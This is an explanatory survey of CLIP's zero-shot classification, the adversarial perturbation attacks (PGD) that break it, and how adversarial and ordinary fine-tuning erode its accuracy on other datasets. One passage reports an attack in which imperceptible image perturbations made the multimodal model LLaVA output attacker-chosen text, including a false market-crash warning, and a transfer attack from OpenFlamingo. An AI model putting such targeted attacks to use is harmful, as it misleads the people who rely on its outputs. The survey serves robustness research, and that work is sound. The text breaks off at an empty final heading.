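# Zero-shot generalisation in CLIP, and how adversarial defences erode or preserve it

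## How CLIP classifies images and how small perturbations mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). An ordinary image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of categories that it learned from labelled examples. With CLIP, the user supplies the categories as text when classifying the images. To sort photographs into snakes, turtles and lizards, the user types those three names and needs no labelled photographs of any of them. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and they speak of zero-shot generalisation when a model does it well on many datasets it wasn't specifically trained for.

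Like nearly all neural networks, CLIP can be misled by changes to a photograph that are too small to notice. Someone who knows the model's weights can alter each pixel slightly so that CLIP almost always puts the photograph in a wrong category. Many defences against such attacks also damage CLIP's zero-shot ability.

### Two encoders and 400 million captions

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce lists with the same number of entries, so an image and a sentence can be represented as two arrows in the same space. The angle between the arrows indicates how well the image and sentence match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they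 are at right angles.

OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training ran in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. For each batch the encoders embed every image and every text, which gives $N^2$ possible pairings, about a billion, of which only $N$ are real. The training objective raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and text $j$, scaled to length 1, and $s$ is a positive scale factor, the loss is

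$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The first denominator sums over all the texts in the batch, and the second sums over all the images. The first term is small when image $i$ fits its own caption better than it fits the other 32,767. The second is small when caption $i$ fits its own image better than it fits the other images. Training also adjusts $s$, up to a cap of 100.

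This objective doesn't use categories. It trains the model to pick each image's caption from whichever captions are in the same batch. It also doesn't require an embedding to stay the same when the pixels change slightly, because all the training images are unaltered.

### From class names to a prediction

Zero-shot classification reuses the first half of that test and replaces the captions with class names:

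1. Write a short text, or prompt, for each class. The usual template is "a photo of a" followed by the class name.
2. Pass each prompt through the text encoder. Some evaluations write several prompts per class and average their embeddings.
3. Pass the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each class embedding.
5. Multiply the similarities by the scale factor and apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1.

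For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, with $c_k(x)$ the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{s\,c_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s\,c_j(x)}}.$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability. It needs to compute the text embeddings only once, and they then act like the fixed weights of an ordinary classifier.

The scale factor matters because CLIP's similarities for rival classes lie close together. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the scale as 100. (Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, divide by a "temperature" instead; a scale of 100 is a temperature of 0.01.)

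In an invented example, an image has similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 with the prompts for cat, dog and car. CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get 27, 24 and 20, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 95, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Without the scaling, cat would still rank first, but the probabilities would be nearly equal, at roughly 34, 33 and 32 per cent.

If the first similarity falls to 0.25 and the second rises to 0.26, the probabilities become about 27 per cent for cat and 73 per cent for dog, so CLIP's answer changes from cat to dog. The angle between the image embedding and each prompt's embedding has changed by little more than one degree.

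Gaps this narrow also occur in practice. In a sample run on OpenAI's page, CLIP classifies a picture from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and assigns 65.31 per cent to "snake" and 12.29 per cent to "turtle". Working backwards through the softmax gives a difference of about 0.017 between the two similarities.

### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, computed so that the model gets the image wrong. The attacker needs a measure of wrongness and a limit on the change. The measure is normally the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the invented example it rises from 0.05 to 1.3 when the answer flips from cat to dog. The limit is the attack budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The attacker then looks for the perturbation $\delta$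 that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest single entry of $\delta$, ignoring its sign. The prompts stay as they are; only the image changes.

Budgets are usually multiples of 1/255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by one step. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible in *Robust CLIP*, and think a user paying close attention could notice changes of 4/255.

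The standard way to search for the perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general-purpose attack. It starts from the image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right).$$

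The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original image. Ten rounds of this make the attack that most CLIP papers call PGD-10. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

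Changing each pixel by one brightness step can be enough to mislead CLIP because the attacker controls every input value at once. CLIP's usual input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. To a first approximation, the loss can rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over these values. Each contribution is tiny, but PGD gives them all the same sign, so they add up, whereas in random noise they mostly cancel.

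*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 to clean images from 16 datasets barely changed CLIP's average accuracy, which was 61.61 per cent with the noise and 61.51 per cent without it. A PGD attack limited to 1/255 reduced it to 2.70 per cent.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images of digits and small objects, and the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was reasonable for the small networks they studied, but results on CLIP can depend heavily on how an experimenter runs the attack, as the baseline figures below show.

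In nearly all of this work, the attacker has full access to CLIP's weights and gradients, which is realistic because anyone can download the model. However, the attacker may not know about the defence. Malik and colleagues, for instance, compute each attack before applying their defence, so the attack does not account for it. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

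Perturbations can also affect tasks other than classification, because many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder as a frozen component. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through that encoder. They tried six target texts, including a false warning that financial markets were crashing, on 25 images each with a perturbation budget of 2/255. LLaVA produced the attacker's text in all 150 cases. Each attack took up to 10,000 steps, whereas ten are usually enough to cause a misclassification.

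An attacker does not need access to the target system. The same team attacked images using OpenFlamingo, another system built on CLIP's encoder, and then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on images attacked at 4/255.

### Sixteen datasets and two numbers

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) first posed the problem of making CLIP robust on tasks outside the defence's training data, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They tested on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, and 15 other datasets. Later papers kept this format, and researchers now usually test on a suite of 16 datasets.

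Researchers measure a model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy on each dataset. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and is meaningful only when the attack and its budget are specified. Researchers call robust accuracy zero-shot robustness when they measure it on datasets not used to train the defence.

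Xing and colleagues measured undefended CLIP on the whole suite with PGD-10:

| Dataset | Content | Clean (%) | PGD at 1/255 (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | small images, 10 classes | 85.12 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR100 | small images, 100 classes | 57.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| STL10 | objects, 10 classes | 96.40 | 11.0 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | objects, 1,000 classes | 59.69 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
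| Caltech101 | objects | 85.66 | 14.67 | 0.59 |
| Caltech256 | objects | 81.72 | 8.47 | 0.12 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 87.44 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 65.46 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Food101 | dishes | 83.88 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 52.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 58.50 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Country211 | photographs by country | 15.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
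| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 20.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 42.59 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DTD | textures | 40.64 | 2.98 | 0.11 |
| PCAM | lymph-node tissue | 52.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **61.51** | **2.70** | **0.09** |

At one brightness step, three datasets of everyday objects, Caltech101, STL10 and Caltech256, account for nearly four fifths of the average accuracy that remains under attack, which is 2.70 per cent. One plausible reason is that broad categories leave wider gaps between the similarities than aircraft models do, although CIFAR10 has ten equally broad classes and keeps only 0.74 per cent. At four steps, almost no accuracy remains on any dataset.

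PCAM needs separate handling because it has only two classes, tumour or no tumour, so CLIP's clean accuracy of 52.02 per cent is close to chance. Under attack, accuracy falls to 0.08 per cent, far below chance, because the attacker knows the right answer and pushes CLIP away from it. A defence that only randomised CLIP's answers on PCAM would score about 50 per cent there, which would add about three points to the 16-dataset average.

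Other researchers also find almost no robustness in undefended CLIP. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 1.0 per cent accuracy under attack at 1/255 on the same 16 datasets, for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues tested a larger version, ViT-L/14, on 13 zero-shot datasets. Its accuracy averaged 73.1 per cent on clean images and fell to 0.0 under stronger attacks of 100 steps each at 2/255.

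Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, report a very different baseline, with undefended CLIP keeping 17.38 per cent accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks used to check PGD results, accuracy at the same budget fell to 1.74 per cent. So most of the apparent robustness came from their PGD attack failing to find perturbations that existed. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

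Their suite also differs slightly from the one in the table, with TinyImageNet in place of Country211. On Caltech101, they report a clean accuracy of 32.42 per cent for undefended CLIP, while Xing and colleagues report 85.66 per cent. A gap that large on unaltered images must come from the set-up, so comparisons between defences are much more reliable within one paper than across two.

It is easy to raise robust accuracy slightly from a baseline of 2.70 per cent. Even the random noise in the experiment by Xing and colleagues raised it to 3.86 per cent. It is harder to raise it substantially without lowering clean accuracy on any dataset, which matters because people use zero-shot models on categories that the developers never tested. A loss on one dataset may not show in the average. The noise left average clean accuracy unchanged only because a rise on EuroSAT from 42.59 to 53.24 per cent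 offset losses elsewhere, including a fall on CIFAR10 from 85.12 to 81.18 per cent.

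## What makes zero-shot classification valuable, and what the term leaves open

CLIP's main practical advantage is that one set of weights can classify images of dishes, dog breeds or street scenes. Adding a category takes a line of text and one more pass through the text encoder, with no retraining.

The text can also specify which meaning of a class name is intended. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that replacing bare class names with full prompts, and averaging 80 of them per class, raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped with pet photographs.

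### OpenAI's results in 2021

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, covering tasks such as reading text in images, recognising actions in videos and working out where a photograph was taken. The best version classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. (The 59.69 per cent in the table above comes from a smaller version.) An earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams, had reached 11.5 per cent in 2017. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

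To estimate how many labelled images the text replaces, the team also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image features and looked at how many labelled examples per class they needed to match zero-shot classification. The median dataset needed 5.4. ImageNet needed 16 and one dataset needed an estimated 184, but on Flowers102 and EuroSAT a classifier trained on a single example per class was already better than zero-shot classification.

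Results varied just as much when zero-shot CLIP was compared with a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50's features with all the available labels. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of 27 datasets. It was more than 20 points ahead on StanfordCars and Food101, and more than 10 points behind on Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft. It did poorly on satellite images (such as EuroSAT), tumour detection (PCAM), counting objects and German traffic signs, and could be close to random when judging the distance to the nearest car. A defence can't reduce clean accuracy much on EuroSAT and PCAM because it is already low.

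CLIP also lost less accuracy than usual under distribution shift, when the kind of image changes. The team used seven datasets that show ImageNet-type objects in new ways, such as sketches, video frames and household items photographed from odd angles. ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, makes five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75 per cent. Papers on this subject call the property "robustness", but it has little to do with resisting attacks, since the same model that handles sketches fails when an attacker changes each pixel by one brightness step.

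### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

People use "zero-shot" for at least three different conditions:

- The model had no labelled examples from the task.
- The training data contained no images from the test distribution, meaning neither copies of the test images nor others of the same kind.
- The training data never showed the concept. This is the traditional meaning in computer vision, where zero-shot learning meant recognising unseen categories.

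For CLIP, the term "zero-shot" guarantees only the absence of labelled examples. Even this needs qualifying, because OpenAI's team repeatedly checked their progress on full validation sets, which often hold thousands of labelled images. Radford and colleagues openly used the term to mean generalisation to unseen datasets.

OpenAI did not remove test images from CLIP's training data, but it checked for duplicates afterwards. Across 35 datasets the median overlap was 2.2 per cent, and the duplicates rarely changed a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a dataset of birds. This suggests that duplicates did little to raise CLIP's scores, but it doesn't show how many training images resembled the test images in style without being copies.

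To cover as many concepts as it could, OpenAI collected its 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and all the entries of WordNet, a database of word meanings. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the class names were among the queries.

CLIP's developers found that its training data happened to contain almost no images resembling the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic dataset. CLIP scored 88 per cent on MNIST, worse than a linear classifier working on raw pixels. The developers concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead relies on its training data being varied enough to cover nearly everything.

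### How much the training data explains

The main objection to CLIP's reputation is that, if its training data showed nearly every test concept in nearly every style, a high score may reflect the data's coverage more than any ability to generalise.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the data from the other things that were new about CLIP. They measured *effective robustness*, which for a model $f$ is

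$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy under shift expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Gains under shift therefore don't count if the model's higher ImageNet accuracy already predicts them.

The team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained the same image network on these photographs twice, once with CLIP's objective and this text as captions, and once as an ordinary classifier with labels. Both kinds of model followed the same trend under distribution shift, and neither came near the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

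A second experiment instead removed language from training on a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions reached 37.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent under distribution shift. A model trained first on the images alone, and then with labels found by searching the captions for class names, reached 35.7 and 18.8 per cent, with similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also found no benefit from prompts or from the contrastive loss. Captions helped indirectly, by making varied data easier to assemble.

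One suspected reason the data matters is that it contains near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions of about the same size. They removed duplicates, added ImageNet's training images, and then deleted every image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image is. For the test set of sketches, they deleted 8.3 million images. CLIP retrained on the remainder scored 44.78 per cent on the sketches, down from 50.21. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14 per cent, so close matches account for only a small part of CLIP's lead.

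The deletion had left millions of other sketches and paintings in the data, however. Many of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION and trained CLIP on these alone, and compared the result with models trained on equally large sets that did include renditions:

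| Training set (57 million pairs) | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP models lose more than half of their accuracy on renditions when trained without them. This is the best evidence for the objection, because the training sets are the same size and accuracy on natural images stays about the same. It also corrects the group's 2023 result, which probably owed much to sketches left in the training data. The models are much weaker than OpenAI's, but the gap was stable from 4 million to 57 million images, and the team expects it to persist with more images.

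CLIP models can partly transfer what they learn from one visual style to another. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. With almost only natural images in training, accuracy was 19.5 per cent. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1 per cent. Models that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3 per cent. Adding the other styles alone therefore achieved a little over two fifths of the improvement seen when those sketches were included too.

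One of their results, which is relevant to fine-tuning, shows that training on part of a domain can be worse than training on none of it. Adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes, from 30.1 to 28.1 per cent, possibly because the model learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen drawn. When the team instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent.

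### Common and rare concepts

The objection also applies to concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks occur in five training collections. A pair counted only if the concept was in both the image and the caption. The team then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $n$:

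$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} n.$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, $b$, so going from a hundred examples to a thousand helps about as much as going from a hundred thousand to a million.

The link with frequency could reflect some other factor, so the team ran two checks. The trend held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and it also appeared in models trained on purely synthetic images, which had a different mix of concepts. They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as wormsnake and tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of that gap may exist because similar species are hard to tell apart, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

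Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's performance does not amount to zero-shot generalisation. That is fair if the term means recognising concepts absent from training. But a model trained on many photographs of kingbirds still has to recognise the bird in a new photograph, and it could do that well even if its accuracy depends on how often a concept appeared in training.

Researchers also disagree about new combinations of familiar things. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the frequency study, tested CLIP on images whose objects had all occurred in training, but never together. When CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, it did about as well on these images as on familiar combinations, and how often the individual objects appeared in training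 predicted its success.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect of context. They generated 200,000 images, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else, and ranked the pairs by how often the two words appear in the same caption, relative to chance. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5 per cent of pairs than for the most usual 5 per cent. A much larger model reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

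The two results can both be right because Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a success if the right answer was among CLIP's top ten, while Qu and Xie required the correct class to come first. CLIP seems to recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but with a smaller margin over the wrong answers. The smaller margin may also make objects in unusual settings easier to attack, although neither team tested this.

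### CLIP's successors

CLIP's design is still widely used. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls contrastive training with two encoders the dominant paradigm for visual representations that transfer between tasks. *SigLIP 2*, by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, is among the best-known successors. The SigLIP family replaces the softmax in CLIP's training objective with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each image-text pair. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders by how well they serve language models, and combinations using SigLIP 2 take the first nine places.

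The best models now score well above the original CLIP on zero-shot ImageNet classification. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's model averages 86.6 per cent across ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, and that it gets better zero-shot image results than SigLIP 2. An intermediate version scored 83.3 per cent on ImageNet itself, compared with CLIP's 76.2.

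Their work also qualifies the view that only the data matters. With the training set fixed at 2.3 billion pairs, changes to the training method improved accuracy more under distribution shift than on ImageNet. For instance, finishing training at a higher image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the six-test average. These are gains in plain accuracy, so they don't directly contradict Fang and colleagues, who measured effective robustness.

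Zero-shot classification is still unreliable on some tasks, even for models with high ImageNet scores. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports an average score of 71.24 per cent for a large first-generation SigLIP model on a mixture of tests that includes satellite images, facial expressions and tumour detection. Further training raised the average to 72.15 per cent.

Researchers still test defences on the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021. The main reason, given by Malik and colleagues, is that many other systems depend on CLIP's frozen image encoder.

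Researchers probably also keep using CLIP so that they can compare their results with earlier work. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compares its defence with eight earlier ones, and anyone who switched to a newer encoder would have to rerun all eight. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also present defences for CLIP. Success on CLIP is weaker evidence that a defence would work on SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, which have different training data and methods.

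### What a defence has to preserve

Defences should protect the breadth of what CLIP recognises, whichever side of the dispute over generalisation is right. If CLIP has learned general visual features from varied data, training it further on a narrow dataset can distort them. If its abilities mostly reflect what its data covered, the loss is harder to repair, because the narrow dataset lacks the images from which CLIP learned the rest.

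ImageNet, a common choice for adversarial fine-tuning, has 1,000 classes and about one image for every 300 image-text pairs in CLIP's training data. It is also more uniform, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up about 1 per cent of ImageNet's training images, compared with 14 per cent of the deduplicated LAION collection.

Even lightly adapting CLIP to ImageNet can make it less accurate on other kinds of image. When Radford and colleagues left CLIP's encoder unchanged and fitted only a new linear classifier to ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, by 3.8 on objects in unusual positions and by 2.8 on sketches.

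## How fine-tuning on one dataset lowers accuracy on others

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at one task. Adversarial fine-tuning is a defence that does this with attacked images. Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered images also lowers CLIP's accuracy on other datasets, so attacked images do not explain all of the accuracy lost when CLIP is fine-tuned as a defence.

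In a control run, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 57.64 to 77.06 per cent, while the average over the usual 16 datasets fell from 61.51 to 55.80. Accuracy fell by 19 points on Food101, 15 on EuroSAT and 12 on Flowers102. It fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR10, whose broad object classes resemble TinyImageNet's, and rose by 2.4 on CIFAR100. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than five points even though TinyImageNet takes its classes from it, perhaps because training on 200 classes made the model more likely to mistake images of the other 800 for them.

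The control run gave CLIP almost no protection, raising robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 2.70 to 2.91 per cent. The same team also trained adversarial defences on TinyImageNet. With one of these, Mao and colleagues' TeCoA, average clean accuracy fell to 40.25 per cent. If the effects of ordinary fine-tuning and adversarial training are additive, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of that loss.

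### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out one cause of the damage in a model simple enough for proofs. It has two linear layers. A feature extractor $B$ plays the part of the encoder and turns an input $x$ into features, and a "head" $v$ turns the features into an output:

$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx.$$

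Fine-tuning adjusts both layers. The alternative is linear probing, which keeps $B$ as it is and trains only the head. For a training input $x$ with correct output $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the feature extractor is

$$\nabla_B\,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,(f(x)-y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

Because of the factor $x^{\top}$, $B$ changes only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so the features of any input orthogonal to all those directions don't change. But the head also changes, and it applies to every input.

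For example, suppose inputs have two entries, there is a single feature, and pretraining has produced $B=(1,1)$ and $v=1$. The correct output is 2 for both (1,0) and (0,1), but the fine-tuning data contains only (1,0).

| | Head $v$ | Features $B$ | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| After linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

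Linear probing has to double the head, which corrects both outputs. Fine-tuning can raise the head and the first feature weight together. They start equal and receive equal updates, so both reach $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, where their product is 2. The second feature weight is still 1, so the second output is about 1.41 instead of 2. Both methods fit the training input perfectly, but only linear probing gets the other input right. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in the feature weights feature distortion.

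The example favours linear probing, because the pretrained features are already perfect apart from their scale. If the correct outputs were 2 and 1, linear probing would miss the second by 1 and fine-tuning by only 0.41. The paper's theorem also assumes good pretrained features and test inputs well outside the training data. With a deliberately weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was 71 per cent accurate on shifted images and linear probing 66 per cent.

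With good features, the experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuned networks averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy on the kind of data they had trained on and 59.3 per cent on shifted data, compared with 82.9 and 66.2 for linear probing. CLIP scored 52.4 per cent on artistic renditions after fine-tuning on ImageNet and 70.6 after linear probing. Fine-tuning still did worse on shifted data with early stopping, reaching 61.3 per cent against 67.1 for linear probing, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

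The theory also suggests that training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model would help. In the example, the head would already be at 2 when fine-tuning began, so the training error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. This two-step method, LP-FT, averaged 85.7 per cent accuracy on familiar data and 68.9 per cent on shifted data, better than either step alone.

Feature distortion can't fully explain CLIP's loss of accuracy, though. In the linear model, freezing the head at 1 would leave the output for (0,1) unchanged. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) froze the classifier, using the fixed text embeddings of the class names, but CLIP still lost accuracy on other tasks. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on nine tasks in turn, then scored it with equal weight on those tasks and on tasks where CLIP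 was already accurate. The final score was 4.6 points below the original model's, even though it included the tasks they had trained on.

Kumar and colleagues also found the predicted difference in their own measurements, though it was small. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In a deep network, images of different things pass through the same weights, so an update that fits one image also moves the features of others.

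### Lost alignment and lost knowledge

Zero-shot accuracy can fall because the image encoder has lost visual knowledge or because its embeddings no longer align with the text embeddings. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every image embedding and left the text embeddings unchanged, the angles between image embeddings would stay the same, and the encoder would separate cats from dogs as well as before. But the embeddings of the prompts for "cat" and "dog" would now point in the wrong directions, so zero-shot accuracy could drop to chance even though the encoder had lost no visual knowledge.

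Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, separate the two by fitting a new linear classifier to the image features of each test dataset, using labelled examples. If this linear-probe accuracy holds up, the encoder can still tell the classes apart, whatever has happened to the alignment. They define the change on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as

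$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}}(\mathcal{D})=A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\text{fine-tuned},\mathcal{D})-A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\text{pretrained},\mathcal{D}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is not the dataset used for fine-tuning. A negative value means what they call concept forgetting.

They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on ten datasets, one at a time, with six existing methods. Averaged over the ten, the results were:

| Method | What it trains | Accuracy on the tuned dataset (%) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
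|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | both encoders, with CLIP's contrastive loss | 92.2 | −5.1 |
| FLYP-CE | both encoders, with cross-entropy | 91.7 | −3.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning | image encoder and a classifier that starts from the text embeddings | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| LP-FT | the same, after linear probing | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| L2SP | as in standard fine-tuning, with a penalty on changes to the encoder's weights | 90.8 | −1.6 |
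| L2SP after linear probing | as in LP-FT, with the same penalty | 90.7 | +0.3 |

All six methods score within 1.5 points of one another on the tuned dataset, so accuracy there is a poor measure of forgetting. How far accuracy falls on other datasets depends heavily on which dataset is used for tuning. Standard fine-tuning on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, lowered it by an average of 11.1 points, and fine-tuning on MNIST's handwritten digits lowered it by 8.8. The average drop was 1.3 points for ImageNet and only 1.0 for CIFAR-100. Tuning on a dataset with varied images probably uses more of the features that other tasks need.

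Larger models lost less accuracy. In a separate comparison on five test datasets, standard fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for ViT-B/32 and by 2.3 points for the larger ViT-L/14.

Alignment can also fail when the encoders have not changed. CoOp freezes both encoders and learns a better prompt, made of free numbers instead of words, from a few labelled images. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested CoOp with 16 images per class. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points on average on classes from the same datasets that were not in the training set. Because the image encoder was unchanged, the whole loss came from the text side.

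Fine-tuning on captions instead of class labels also causes forgetting. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT4V, a collection of images with detailed captions, lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4 per cent. The paper's method, which divides the new learning among several sub-networks, reduced the drop to less than 1 per cent.

Zero-shot classification needs knowledge and alignment together, so linear-probe results tend to understate the practical loss.

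### How much zero-shot accuracy survives

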